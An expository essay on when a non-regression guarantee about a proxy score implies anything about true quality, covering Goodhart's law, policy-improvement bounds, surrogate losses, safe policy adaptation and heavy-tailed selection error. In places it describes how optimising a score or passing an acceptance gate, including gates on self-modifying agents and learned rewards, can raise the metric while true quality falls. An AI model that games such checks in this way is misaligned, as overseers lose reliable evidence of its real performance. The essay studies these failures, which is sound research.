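# What a guarantee about a proxy score shows about true quality

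## Proxy scores, true quality and what a non-regression guarantee says

A proxy score is something people measure in place of a quality they want but cannot measure directly. A software team counts the tests a program passes because nobody can watch every future run. Developers of language models train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and use its output, called a learned reward, in place of people's judgement. Doctors running a trial may record whether a tumour shrank when they want to know how long patients will live. True quality is whatever the score stands in for, such as correctness in use or survival. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write M (for metric) for the score and G (for goal) for the quality.

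Many systems now change by a loop. A person or a program proposes a new version, and an automatic rule, the acceptance gate, decides whether it replaces the current one. The simplest gate scores both versions and lets the new one in only if

M(new) ≥ M(old).

A non-regression guarantee, or monotone guarantee, is a proof or rule that ensures this inequality holds for every accepted change. Because it holds at each change, the score never falls below its starting value, however many changes are accepted.

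Gates in practice tend to be more elaborate. In *ESCROW* (2026), a system for maintaining AI agents in business workflows, a new version passes if it keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the original version's score in every category of task, where ε is a small tolerance. With a single total score, a gain in one category could hide a loss in another. Each new version is compared with the original, not the last accepted version, so it may score below its immediate predecessor and still pass.

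None of these inequalities contains G, so nothing about G follows from them. If true quality were the exact reverse of the score (G = −M), every accepted change would still satisfy M(new) ≥ M(old), but every change that raised the score would make the system worse. We expect a sensible test suite to do better than this, but that expectation rests on a further assumption about how the tests relate to use, called the bridge premise. In its simplest form, the premise is that for any two versions the gate may compare, if M(new) ≥ M(old), then G(new) ≥ G(old). Anyone with grounds for this premise can turn a guarantee about the score into a guarantee about quality. The grounds have to come from outside the gate, for instance from measuring G itself occasionally or from knowing how the test cases were produced.

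Putting G itself in the gate is difficult because a gate has to finish and return an answer, while G can depend on everything the system will ever do. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define the gate as a program that always halts and the true score as a function that may not be computable. They prove that, for programs in general, no such gate accepts all the real improvements and nothing else. A gate can instead use a bounded score, which a finite run can compute. Guarantees are then possible, but they cover only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one.

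### Five claims about an update

When people call an update "no worse than before", they may mean different things. One difference is whether they mean the measured score, which is the score on the cases someone ran, or the expected score, which is the average score over all the cases the same source could supply.

Suppose a program has 100 tests. Version one passes 90 of them, version two passes 93 and version three passes 96. But version one gives the correct result in 95 per cent of real uses, version two in 94 per cent and version three in 92 per cent. A gate that counts passed tests accepts both new versions.

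| Claim | Does it hold for the invented program? |
|---|---|
| (1) The measured score did not fall | Yes |
| (2) The expected score did not fall | The totals do not settle it |
| (3) True quality did not fall on average | No |
| (4) No single case became worse | No |
| (5) True quality is above a required level | It depends on the level |

The gate checked that the measured score did not fall, and this is the only claim in the table that the gate's rule guarantees on its own. Even this claim needs some care when a system draws its answers partly at random, as language models usually do. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) point out in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that two runs of the same model can produce different scores.

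The expected score is harder to estimate. A net gain of three tests may come from three repairs and no breakages, or from ten repairs and seven breakages. In the second case, if the tests are independent draws from their source, the standard error of the net gain is about four tests. A gain of three could then easily occur even if the expected score had fallen slightly.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two similar-sounding release rules that behave very differently under this kind of noise. A "no detected harm" rule allows an update unless the data show a significant loss. A non-inferiority rule allows it only if the data show that any loss is smaller than a stated tolerance. Suppose the true expected loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The probability of releasing the harmful update is about 0.56 under the "no detected harm" rule, compared with about 0.0008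 under the non-inferiority rule. Noisier data make the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass, when they should make a safety check harder to pass.

In one of their simulations, with 32 groups of 512 cases each, one group had fallen just beyond the tolerance. The "no detected harm" rule released the update in 99.7 per cent of trials, while an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 per cent. The violation was tiny, so the gap reflects the difference between the two rules more than the amount of damage. These error rates also assume a single candidate, fixed before anyone looks at the certification data. When Zhang and colleagues put 100 harmful candidates through an uncorrected test and released any that passed, at least one got through in 97.5 per cent of trials.

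For the invented program, true quality fell on average, and more tests from the same source might not have revealed it. Plausibly, the tests concentrate on rare, awkward inputs, and the changes that fixed the program's handling of those inputs made it worse on common ones. If the tests were a random draw from real use, and a pass always meant a correct result, the expected score would equal the true quality. Together, these two conditions are also a bridge premise, and they are hard to meet.

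An audit on live traffic comes closer to satisfying it than a fixed test suite does. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) compares the old and new models on the inputs that users send, with labels for some of them. An update counts as safe if its expected loss exceeds the old model's by less than a tolerance, so the guarantee allows a small regression. The basic guarantee also assumes that the traffic keeps coming from one distribution, and what it shows about true quality depends on the labels being right.

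The new version also has per-case regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If the mix of uses is unchanged, the correct share can drop by three points only if at least three per cent of uses went from right to wrong. On the tests, the rise from 90 to 93 could have included anywhere from zero to seven regressions. Averages can hide these regressions, and averaging over smaller groups only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues concede that a group can keep its mean while some formerly correct examples in it become wrong.

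A gate can check for such cases directly. The regression guard in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays a collection of past cases and reports a failure if any case's score drops by a set amount on any metric, even if other scores improve. The paper acknowledges that the guard can detect only regressions that the collection exercises, and that the evaluator's errors carry over to its results. It also notes that the metrics cover task performance, so the result shows non-regression only in measured reliability and doesn't cover alignment with human values.

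Balachandran's starting point gives another check, which needs no labels. If two versions give the same output on a case, and only the output matters, neither can be worse than the other on that case. So if two classifiers disagree on one per cent of traffic, their overall accuracy differs by at most one percentage point, and at most one per cent of all cases can be regressions.

All three versions of the invented program meet a true-quality requirement of 90 per cent. Version three fails a requirement of 93 per cent, and all three fail one of 99 per cent. A rule that only compares each version with an earlier one would not reveal that none of them reached 99 per cent. Requirements for safety-critical equipment often set an absolute level like these.

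Some of these claims imply others. If no single case in use became worse, true quality did not fall on average, given the same mix of uses. If true quality did not fall and the old version met the required level, the new version meets it too. The converses do not hold, because an average can stay the same while individual cases get worse, and a system can meet a modest requirement while its quality declines. Inferring true quality from the measured or expected score requires a bridge premise that links the two.

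### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy can fail

Long before automatic gates existed, people suspected that a score stops tracking quality once people target it. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart writes, in an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country picked the measure of money whose relation to incomes had so far looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets.

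At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia hosted the conference and published his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, in the 1976 conference volume. He later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. In 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

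Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar claim about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably made it first. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Goodhart's version, the statistical relation collapses, so a high score is no longer evidence about G. Campbell was also concerned that using the score damages G.

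Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. They begin with a decision-maker who keeps only the states of the world in which the metric M reaches some threshold. An acceptance gate does much the same, with the current version's score as the threshold.

- Regressional: a score is quality plus error, so a choice of high scores is also a choice of lucky errors. The student who comes top in one exam is probably able, and probably also had a good day. In the simplest model the winners are still better than average, only by less than their scores suggest, so this mechanism by itself shrinks gains and need not reverse them. No one can avoid it with an inexact score.
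- Extremal: the search for high scores leads into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. Past that limit the damage is worse than the reading suggests.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the quality. If a teacher alters the grades, the marks go up and nobody has learned anything. A programmer who writes special code for the 100 tests does the same.
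- Adversarial: another party with aims of its own responds to the score. In a story that may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The mechanisms often occur together, and rising scores rarely show which of them are at work. This matters because regressional error calls for discounting the gain, while extremal, causal or adversarial failure can mean that true quality did not improve at all.

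None of this proves that every proxy fails. Goodhart himself wrote "will tend to", and in small models, optimizing a proxy can either lower or raise true utility. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth supposes that happiness x and beauty y both matter, so that true utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources are limited (2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero). Maximizing x gives about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, with utility 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2, with utility 4. A gate that required x never to fall could accept every step in both cases. In another of Neth's models, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility.

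Neth also gives a condition under which maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition is that some feature the proxy ignores starts above its minimum, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In the example of happiness and beauty, the condition holds when the starting point is x = 3 and y = 3, because no attainable state without beauty has utility above about 4.25. It fails when the starting point is x = 2 and y = 2, because the starting utility is lower.

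## Theorems under which a better proxy score means better true quality

The simplest bridge premise is rarely defensible for every pair of versions a gate might compare. Several theorems establish results about G under weaker assumptions, and their proofs are short enough to show what each assumption contributes.

### A uniform limit on the error

Suppose that for every version v that the gate may ever see,

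|M(v) − G(v)| ≤ ε.

The quality of the new version is then at least M(new) − ε, and the quality of the old version is at most M(old) + ε. Subtracting one from the other gives

G(new) − G(old) ≥ M(new) − M(old) − 2ε.

If the score rises by more than 2ε, quality has therefore risen too. With ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score must rise by more than 0.04 to guarantee this. If it rises by less, quality may have fallen. For example, the score could rise from 0.80 to 0.83 while quality falls from 0.82 to 0.81.

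The error does not build up over a chain of updates. Since the inequality holds for any two versions, it holds for the first and the last, and the versions in between drop out:

G(last) − G(first) ≥ M(last) − M(first) − 2ε.

If ten updates each add 0.01 to the score, no single update shows a gain in quality, but together they add 0.10, so quality has risen by at least 0.06. A gate that only prevents the score from falling gives a weaker guarantee, that quality never drops more than 0.04 below its starting level. Under this premise, even a chain like the one Moser and colleagues constructed, where quality falls at every step, could lose no more than 0.04 in total, however long it ran.

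A constant offset between score and quality doesn't affect comparisons between versions. If a test suite is harder than real use, so that every version scores 0.10 below its true quality, give or take 0.02, the 0.10 cancels when we subtract one version's score from another's. The offset does matter when checking whether a single version's quality exceeds a required level, because there is no second score to cancel it.

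The invented program with 100 tests had scores of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96 and qualities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.92. Score minus quality ranges from −0.05 to +0.04, so ε is at least 0.045 for any choice of offset. With ε = 0.045 and a score gain of 0.06, the inequality limits the loss in quality to at most 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03, which equals the program's actual loss from 0.95 to 0.92.

The premise is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every version, including those that a search finds because their scores are unusually high. If M and G are only correlated, the link holds for typical versions and supports weaker bounds. M here is the expected score, so anyone working from a finite test run must also allow for sampling error.

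A uniform error can grow when estimates guide many decisions in a row. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, quote a standard bound for an agent that estimates the value of each state under its current policy, with an error of at most ε everywhere, and then switches to whichever actions look best. The new policy can be worse than the old one in any state, by up to

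2γε / (1 − γ),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 0.36. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 3.96, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

### Scores that lie below true quality and touch it

A different premise avoids the 2ε altogether. Suppose that for the current version v someone can construct a score L, called a lower-bound surrogate, such that L(w) ≤ G(w) for every version w, and L(v) = G(v). If a candidate w satisfies L(w) ≥ L(v), then

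G(w) ≥ L(w) ≥ L(v) = G(v),

so quality has not fallen. Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues (2022), in *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning*, give the argument in this form. The gain in quality is at least as large as the gain in L. But L generally does not touch G at the new version, so the next step needs a new surrogate. An acceptance gate with a fixed test suite has nothing that corresponds to this.

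The proof fails if the surrogate L lies below G without equalling it at the current version v. Suppose L(v) = 0.60 and G(v) = 0.70. A candidate w with L(w) = 0.65 has a quality of at least 0.65, which may be worse than 0.70. In general, quality can fall by at most the gap between G and L at v, minus the gain in L from v to w.

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses a surrogate of this kind to fit statistical models with hidden variables. An analyst might have the heights of people from two groups with no record of who belongs to which. Write x for the recorded data, z for the hidden memberships and θ for the model's parameters. For any probabilities q(z),

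log p(x | θ) ≥ Σ_z q(z) log [p(x, z | θ) / q(z)],

because the logarithm is concave. The two sides are equal at the current parameters if q(z) is the probability of z given the data and those parameters. EM sets q to these probabilities, chooses the θ that maximises the right-hand side, and repeats. Each round therefore leaves the likelihood p(x | θ) at least as high as before. The likelihood of the recorded data is all that the proof protects. The two fitted groups may correspond to nothing the analyst cares about, and the fit to new data may get worse.

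### Policy improvement in reinforcement learning

Kakade and Langford used the same idea to improve policies safely. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards discounted by γ. The advantage A(s, a) of action a in state s is how much the agent gains, compared with following its old policy throughout, by taking a once and then returning to that policy. An exact identity links the two policies:

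J(new) = J(old) + Σ_s ρ_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a | s) A(s, a),

where ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state s. Nobody knows these visits before running the new policy. Replacing ρ_new with the old policy's visits, ρ_old, gives a surrogate L that people can estimate from existing data. L equals J at the old policy and has the same slope there, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. Further away, L can lie above J, because the new policy may lead the agent into states where it acts badly.

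Conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's method, limits the step by mixing. In each state the agent follows a candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and let b be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. With J rescaled to an average reward per step, they prove that

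J(new) − J(old) ≥ [α / (1 − γ)] × [Ā − 2αγb / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

In the proof, the agent visits states exactly as the old policy would until it first takes an action from the candidate policy, so the average advantage Ā applies up to that point. By step t, the agent has taken at least one such action with probability 1 − (1 − α)^t. If it has, the mix of states may differ, which lowers the expected advantage at that step by at most 2αb. The discounted sum of these expected losses gives the negative term. For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the loss to α², so whenever Ā is positive, some small α guarantees an improvement.

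The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and Ā = 0.1, which indicates a good candidate. Kakade and Langford's recommended α is then 0.0025, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. If the agent adopted the candidate outright (α = 1) and b were 0.5, the same formula would allow a loss of 8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

Even this theorem's guarantee covers a slightly different quantity from the one that matters. Kakade and Langford measure J from a deliberately spread-out set of starting states so that the agent learns about rare states, but in use the agent starts somewhere else. They conclude that it is not possible in general for every update to improve performance from both sets of starting states. They do bound how far the final policy falls short of the best policy from the real starting states, but the bound grows with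 the mismatch between the states the two policies visit.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the need for mixtures. They prove that for any two policies that choose actions at random,

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × D(old, new), with C = 4γb / (1 − γ)².

J is again the discounted total, and b is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The right-hand side therefore never exceeds J and equals J when the policy does not change, so maximising it cannot lower J.

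Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), the practical algorithm in the same paper, drops the penalty term because C is so large that the steps become too small to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, C is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01, the limit Schulman and colleagues set in their robot simulations, would then give a penalty of 396, while the total discounted reward can never exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. TRPO instead maximises L subject to a hard limit on the average divergence across states rather than the maximum, and it estimates the advantages from samples.

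Without the penalty, L no longer has to lie below J, so the first inequality in the proof (G(w) ≥ L(w)) can fail, and a step can raise L while lowering J. Two later papers recover part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves a bound with average divergence in the penalty and uses it to limit how much one TRPO step can lower J. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also derives a worst-case loss that depends on the divergence limit. These results cap the loss at each step, so the permitted losses can add up over many steps, whereas the uniform-error bound limits the total loss to 2ε regardless of the number of steps.

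Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tends to improve steadily in practice, and that it learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A related method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to make them hop or walk forward. But good average results don't restore the theorem's guarantee. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that as training went on, the surrogate became much less predictive of true reward at the sample sizes people normally use. Tomczak, Munoz de Cote and colleagues (2019) showed in *Compatible features for Monotonic Policy Improvement* that using a model to estimate the advantages can also bias the updates.

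Vaswani and colleagues designed surrogates that keep the guarantee for any form of policy, including neural networks. In one version, with rewards between 0 and 1 and K possible actions, a penalty weight of 2γK / (1 − γ)³ is enough. For four actions and γ = 0.99, that is about 7.9 million, so the guarantee again requires very small steps. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacked a variant for large problems that worked with approximated value functions and kept the per-step guarantee.

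All these theorems concern J, the expected value of the reward that someone wrote down. Schulman and colleagues added a penalty for hard foot impacts to their simulated walker's reward, to encourage smooth walking rather than hopping. Their theorem holds with or without that penalty, so without it the same guarantee would have covered a hopping gait.

The same caution applies to language models. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes Kakade and Langford's surrogate for a model that generates text one token at a time, where J is the expected value of a reward R, which scores each response between 0 and 1. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reuses the TRPO bound for agents built on language models, and concludes that raising the surrogate improves the "true return" as long as the change in policy is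 controlled. "True" here means the exact expectation of R. If R is a learned reward or the fraction of tests passed, J is still a proxy score, and getting from J to G requires another bridge premise, such as a uniform bound on |J − G|.

### Surrogate losses in classification

People who train classifiers also optimise a substitute, because the number of errors changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Suppose each case has a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier outputs a number f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin is y × f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. A common substitute is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). It penalises wrong answers and also right answers with margins below 1.

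Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising such a loss leads to few errors. Let E be the error rate of a classifier and H its mean surrogate loss, both over the whole population. Let E* and H* be the lowest values that any function could achieve. Their bound is

ψ(E − E*) ≤ H − H*,

where ψ is a function that depends on the choice of loss. For the hinge loss ψ(t) = t, so the excess error is never larger than the excess hinge loss. For squared loss ψ(t) = t², so an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.1. They call a loss classification-calibrated if driving the excess loss to zero always drives the excess error to zero.

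The hinge case has a short proof. Take one input x, and let p be the probability that its label is +1. Outputs beyond ±1 never reduce the expected hinge loss, so assume f lies between −1 and 1. The expected loss at x is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 − (2p − 1)f.

The minimum expected loss at x is 1 − |2p − 1|. If f has the wrong sign, the expected loss exceeds this minimum by at least |2p − 1|, and the probability of error exceeds its own minimum by exactly |2p − 1|. If f has the right sign, the probability of error is at its minimum. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

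The bound limits how bad a classifier with low loss can be, but errors can still rise when the loss falls. For example, a classifier with margins (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on three cases has a mean hinge loss of 0.9 and makes no errors. If an update changes the margins to (2, 2, −0.1), the mean loss falls to (0 + 0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 0.37, but the classifier now gets one case in three wrong. A gate based on the hinge loss would accept this update as a large improvement.

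If these three cases are the whole population, the minimum error rate and the minimum hinge loss are both zero, and the bound holds before the update (0 ≤ 0.9) and after it (0.33 ≤ 0.37). One minus the hinge loss is a lower bound on accuracy, just as L is a lower bound on G. But it does not touch accuracy at the old version, where it equals 0.1 and accuracy is 1. The update raises this lower bound by about 0.53, which is less than the gap of 0.9, so accuracy can still fall by up to about 0.37. It falls by about 0.33.

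A sufficiently low hinge loss would have ruled out the error. Every wrong answer adds at least 1 to the total loss, so if the mean over three cases is below 1/3, all three answers are correct. A decrease in the loss does not by itself guarantee this.

### A threshold in place of an increase

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) build a method for updating policies around such a level. The agent has learned to behave safely on one task and must adapt to another without losing that safety. A supplied labelling function marks an action as unsafe in a state if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. In use, the agent always takes its policy's most probable action. The policy counts as safe if that action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

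"Which action is most likely?" has an answer that jumps, like the number of errors, so Anisimov and colleagues optimise a smooth score, the total probability of all safe actions in the state. Suppose two of three actions are safe:

| Policy | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Total safe probability | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
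| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |
| C | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Safe |

From A to B, the score rises but the agent's choice becomes unsafe. The total rises because safe action 2 gains more than safe action 1 loses, but the choice depends only on which single action ranks highest. From B to C, the score rises again and the choice becomes safe. Over this range, we therefore can't infer from an increase in the score whether the choice has become safe or unsafe.

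Above 2/3, however, the choice must be safe. With m safe actions, the threshold is m / (1 + m). If the safe actions' total probability exceeds this, their average exceeds 1 / (1 + m), so the most likely safe action does too. The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, which is less than 1 / (1 + m), so none of them can be the most likely action. With two safe actions, no lower threshold would work. For example, if the safe actions have probabilities of 0.33 each and an unsafe action has 0.34, the safe total is 0.66 but the choice is unsafe. Below the threshold, the choice could be safe or unsafe unless the score is very low. In the three-action example, a total below 1/2 guarantees an unsafe choice.

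To cover a whole policy, Anisimov and colleagues require the lowest score across all states with an unsafe action to exceed the threshold for the largest m. They then compute a box of parameter values around the original policy and prove that every policy inside it meets this requirement. During training on the new task, the algorithm moves any parameter that leaves the box back to its edge. Every intermediate policy is therefore safe on the original task, regardless of how many updates there are or whether the score rises or falls between them.

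They tested the method on small grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and the second task has holes in different places. Over ten training runs on a four-by-four grid, ordinary retraining left the agent with a safe path on the original task 10 per cent of the time. The new method did so every time, and agents trained with either method mastered the second task. The theorem's assumptions hold by construction in such a small world, so the experiments are more informative about how much the constraint reduces performance. The reduction was small in Frozen Lake. But the certificate covers only safety, and in the other environment, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining.

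It also depends on the agent always taking its most likely action. If the agent drew actions at random according to its probabilities, a policy just above the 2/3 threshold could choose the unsafe action almost one time in three.

### Who could check each premise

A uniform error bound is easier to refute than to confirm. One version where M and G differ by more than ε disproves it. Twenty versions within the bound support it only for similar versions, and a search for high scores tends to produce different ones. A proof is possible when G has a formula and M approximates it with a known numerical error. For tests or learned rewards, someone would have to keep measuring G on newly accepted versions and be ready to withdraw the guarantee.

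The inequality behind a lower-bound surrogate needs to be checked only once, because it holds for every problem that fits the definitions. Engineers still have to establish the quantities in it. They choose γ themselves, and if rewards lie between 0 and R, no advantage can exceed R / (1 − γ) in size, so that is a safe value for b. The largest divergence over all states is harder to establish. Schulman and colleagues could work with it only in their simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Kakade and Langford's sampling test of the candidate's advantage has a known failure probability, but it requires restarting the agent in chosen states, which is much easier in a simulator than in the real world. The people who decided what the agent should do have to judge whether the written reward matches their intention by looking at what the agent does.

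Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss for classification is calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope and no kink at a margin of zero, which anyone can check on paper. H* is usually unknown, so testers cannot compute the excess loss exactly. But the error rate is at most the mean hinge loss, which they can estimate on fresh cases. This requires correct labels and cases drawn from the same source as those the classifier will handle in use.

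If the states and actions are finite, a computer can check SafeAdapt's threshold in every listed state for every policy in the box. Whoever deploys the agent can confirm that it always takes its most likely action. The labels must come from a person who knows the environment or a simulator that tries each action in each state. If the map leaves out a hole, the certificate can cover a policy that leads the agent into it.

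## Selecting the highest-scoring candidate when the score contains error

A uniform limit on the error has to hold for every version a search might find. People often know something weaker, such as how large the error tends to be among ordinary candidates. The simplest optimiser, best-of-n selection, shows how much this weaker knowledge can guarantee. It draws n candidates from a fixed source and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is M = G + X, where G is the true quality and X is the error.

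### Normal error

Suppose that G is normally distributed across candidates with mean 0 and variance 1, and that X is independent of G and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². A candidate with score m can have quality g only if its error is m − g. The probability density of g, given the score, is therefore proportional to

exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(m − g)²/(2σ²)).

The first factor reflects how common quality g is, and the second how common the required error is. Their product is another normal curve in g, with its peak where g = (m − g)/σ². The expected quality at score m is therefore

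m / (1 + σ²).

With σ = 1, a score of 4 predicts a quality of 2. The gain over an average candidate is real but half the size it appears to be. More draws keep helping, though more and more slowly:

| Candidates drawn (σ = 1) | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

These are averages, and a single comparison is much less reliable. With σ = 1, the quality of a candidate with a known score still has a variance of 1/2. If one candidate scores 4 and another scores 3, the expected difference in quality is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a gate that replaced the lower-scoring candidate with the higher-scoring one would reduce quality about 31 per cent of the time.

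The error may also depend on quality. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected quality at score m becomes m(1 + c)/(1 + σ² + 2c). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves the matching result for all candidates above a high threshold, if quality varies more than the error. That condition guarantees that 1 + c is positive. Without it, 1 + c can be negative, and expected quality then falls as the score rises. With σ² = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected quality at a score of 4 is −1. But score and quality are then negatively correlated across the whole population, so anyone who measured the quality of an ordinary sample would probably notice.

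Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, in the normal case, the correlation between score and quality among candidates above the threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though their expected quality keeps growing. This happens because their scores cluster just above the threshold while their quality still varies widely. A weak correlation among the selected candidates is therefore poor evidence that selection has stopped improving quality.

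### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Power laws are the standard example. Comparing two candidates with the same score m, one of quality 1 and one of quality 0, shows why the tail matters. The better candidate has an error of m − 1 and the worse one an error of m. The table gives the density of the smaller error divided by that of the larger. This ratio is the factor by which the score favours the better candidate.

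| Score m | Normal error (σ = 1) | Exponential error (rate 1) | Power-law error (density falls as x^−3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If the error is normally distributed, the evidence of quality keeps getting stronger as the score rises. If the error is exponential, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. If the error follows a power law, the evidence eventually weakens toward nothing, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

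*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through cases where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. With exponential error, expected quality rises with the selection threshold and then stays level. With power-law error, it rises and then falls back to the population average of 0.5. If errors are usually tiny, expected quality is near 1 when the score is near 1. But no candidate has a quality above 1, so a score of 2 requires an error of at least 1, and errors that large happen to poor candidates almost as often as to good ones. With the power law in the table, expected quality is 0.69 at a score of 2, 0.53 at a score of 10 and 0.503 at a score of 100. A gate that accepted these candidates in order would lower expected quality each time it raised the score.

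Their theorem for this case assumes a power-law exponent above 3, which keeps the variance of the error finite. As a rough guide, they suggest that selecting a share of the population smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality across the population. Even at ρ = 0.99, this threshold is 14 per cent.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. They also assume that, for large t, the error is more than t times as likely as quality to exceed t. Under these conditions, the expected quality of candidates scoring above t approaches the population average as t grows, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

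They also prove that expected quality grows without limit if the error is independent of quality and has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite mean but no upper limit. Selection fails only if the error's tail is heavy relative to that of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when error and quality both follow power laws and quality has the thicker tail, the correlation between score and quality among top candidates tends to 1.

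### Quality below the starting level

Selecting candidates whose score passes a threshold can do worse than a random draw, on average, only if the score's error depends on quality. If the error is independent of quality, a candidate of quality g passes a threshold t when its error is at least t − g, which is at least as likely for a better candidate as for a worse one. The candidates that pass are therefore at least as good, on average, as the population, however heavy the error's tail.

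El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. Quality is at most 0, and its negative follows an exponential distribution. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so simple checks for bias or unequal noise would not detect the problem. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse candidates. Its power-law exponent is 5 at quality 0, 4.1 at quality −9, and closer to 4 at lower qualities. As the threshold rises, selection favours the candidates whose error has the thickest tail, and expected quality falls without limit.

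In a second example, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality is exponential with mean 1 and low-quality candidates tend to have much larger errors. If the density of the error falls as x^−b from a minimum error η, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is close to (η/m)^(b−1). With b = 3, η = 1 and m = 100, that is 0.0001. The lowest possible quality is 0, so the selected candidates are, on average, almost the worst available.

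Error that depends on quality can limit what selection achieves, even when the error is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues take quality to be standard normal and add normal error of variance 4 only to candidates with quality between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from this group, so expected quality cannot grow without limit. They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because as the score rises, the candidates in the group who reach it are increasingly those with quality near 1. If the same error instead applies only to candidates with quality between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is below the population average of 0. This happens even though the error averages zero at every level of quality and the score has a correlation of about 0.8 with quality across the population.

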